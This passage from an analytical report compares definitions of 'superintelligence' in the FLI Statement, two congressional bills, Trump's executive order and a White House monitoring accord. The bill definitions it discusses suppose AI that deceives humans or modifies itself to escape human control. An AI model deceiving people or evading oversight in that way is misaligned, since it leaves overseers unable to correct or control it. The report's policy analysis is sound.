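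There is evidence of a real change of aim in some of these cases. Sutskever had worked on the safety of superintelligence at OpenAI before he made superintelligence his company's only product, and Suleyman described a technical goal narrower in range than AGI. The evidence is weakest for Meta, because Zuckerberg described a different relationship between the machine and its user but named no ability that superintelligence would have and general intelligence would lack.

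### The call for a prohibition

Opponents of the companies' plans also used the word, and defined it more carefully. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supported building it.

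The *Statement* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is nearly the same as Bostrom's 1998 definition, but it refers to tasks instead of fields. "All humans" could again mean each person or everyone working together, so it is unclear whether the prohibition would cover a machine that outperformed every individual but not everyone working together.

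The signatories presented this as the stated goal of many leading AI companies. This summary is roughly right, but the companies' own wording is usually weaker. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever forecast systems better than experts in "most" domains, and Zuckerberg specified no level of performance. Two weeks after the *Statement* appeared, Suleyman wrote that humanist superintelligence was not meant to "beat all humans at all tasks". The proposed prohibition would therefore allow his medical system, although it has "superintelligence" in its name.

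A prohibition on developing superintelligence has to apply before superintelligence exists. A company training a model cannot be certain in advance that the model will significantly outperform everyone, so the company could honestly claim to be building something less capable. The signatories might reply that they were writing a few sentences for the public and that legislators could work out the tests for what counts as superintelligence.

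### Two bills in Congress

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can operate on its own for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, matches or exceeds people across most domains or tasks, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Because the AI only has to match people, not exceed them, the bill's definition includes what many researchers would call AGI.

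A year later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would cover AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. A program that could only design an unstoppable virus would be a superintelligence under the second test, though, like a chess program, it would be too narrow to meet Bostrom's definition.

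Sanders and Casar also wanted to ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", so that regulators could act before a superintelligence existed. These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Deception by itself is a poor warning sign. A poker program deceives its opponents whenever it bluffs, but it is not close to superintelligence, so regulators would have to decide what kind of deception counts.

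The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Regulators can count operations more easily than they can assess intelligence, but the number needed to reach a given level of ability can fall as training methods improve. If a model takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train and better methods halve that number every year, then after three years a company could train an equally skilled model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the threshold.

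Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". Casar answered a different objection, that the United States should not pause without an international agreement, by saying that no other industry sets its own limits on risk. The bill would also require the government to seek such an agreement. Landes reported in November 2026, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, that the Senate and House versions were still in committee.

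### The executive order's definition

The day before Sanders and Casar presented their bill to ban superintelligence, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. He added that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 a week later. In the text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, he argued that existing systems "far exceed" what people envisioned when they first used the term "artificial intelligence". That claim is doubtful, because the Dartmouth proposers of 1955 hoped to simulate every feature of intelligence. Hindustan Times gives another motive, improving AI's public image, and cites a poll in which 73 per cent of respondents would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump's remarks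 at the White House fit this explanation. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, he considered "extreme", "superior" and "supreme", but thought that "super is the best word of all".

In section 1 of the order, Trump described powerful new systems as "not merely artificial intelligence". In section 3, he defined "Super Intelligence" as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. The definition therefore removes the distinction the order gives as its reason. Croxton (2026) objected in *'Super Intelligence'* that the new name was "an existing term of art".

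The statutory definition covers systems whose objectives people have set, so it might exclude a machine that chose its own objectives, which is the kind Vinge and Bostrom feared most. The table applies the four definitions to hypothetical systems.

| System | 2025 *Statement* | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Sanders and Casar's bill, as reported | Trump's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends films | No | No | No | Yes |
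| Can design a virus to kill everyone, and do nothing else | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equals people at most tasks, works alone and could modify itself to escape control | No | Yes | Perhaps not, but banned as a precursor | If people set its objectives |
| Far better than anyone at nearly every mental task | Yes | Only if it also works alone and could escape control | Yes | If people set its objectives |

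The order has little immediate legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that it changes no statute, places no duties on private parties and sets no penalties. Trump went further on 8 October, posting that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, had meanwhile posted a notice that it was changing its terminology. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warned of complications if federal terms diverge from those in state laws and international standards.

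The definition may also change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities described in section 1. The order does not require anyone to publish the proposal, and only Congress could make it law. Section 1 provides little basis for a definition. It describes systems that "amplify human ingenuity" and help people achieve what was previously impossible, a description that also fits older tools such as the telescope, and it does not compare the systems' abilities with those of any person.

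### The accord and the dialogue with China

On the same day as the order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems.

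The accord is one page long, and none of the passages that IANS and Arnold & Porter quote from it defines super intelligence. The commitments apply to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", which usually means the most advanced models available. The order's definition does not extend to the accord, because Trump wrote it only "for purposes of this order" and did not mention the accord. If it did, every company with a program that recommends films would need an outside auditor and a board committee, which would be absurd. In practice, "Super Intelligence" in the accord's title refers to the leading companies' existing and forthcoming models.

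The list of signatories also doesn't show which companies are trying to build superintelligence in the older sense. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting without signing, although his company has a superintelligence team. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, did sign.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. But it has no penalties, as NDTV Profit's "Robust Internal Control" points out, and it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. A company can keep such promises without knowing what superintelligence is, as long as it knows which of its models count as frontier models. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law, in which case legislators would have to supply the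 missing definition of superintelligence.

Trump used the term in the same broad sense when he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has 120 days to report on AI risks. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its report will cover subjects including banking, transport, farming and the water supply, and it may consider whether AI companies should have to report security breaches to the government. These are problems with machines that people already use or soon will.

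The United States and China used different names for their AI talks. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the Trump administration announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents on 25 September, and said both governments had agreed to the term. Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but the Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day.

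Under Trump's order the two names mean the same thing, so the difference may be only one of style. In the older sense of "superintelligence", however, a dialogue about it would concern a machine that most researchers think does not yet exist, rather than something like a hacking incident from last week, which a dialogue about AI can cover. The incident channel suggests that both governments meant to discuss existing systems, which fits the Chinese name better.
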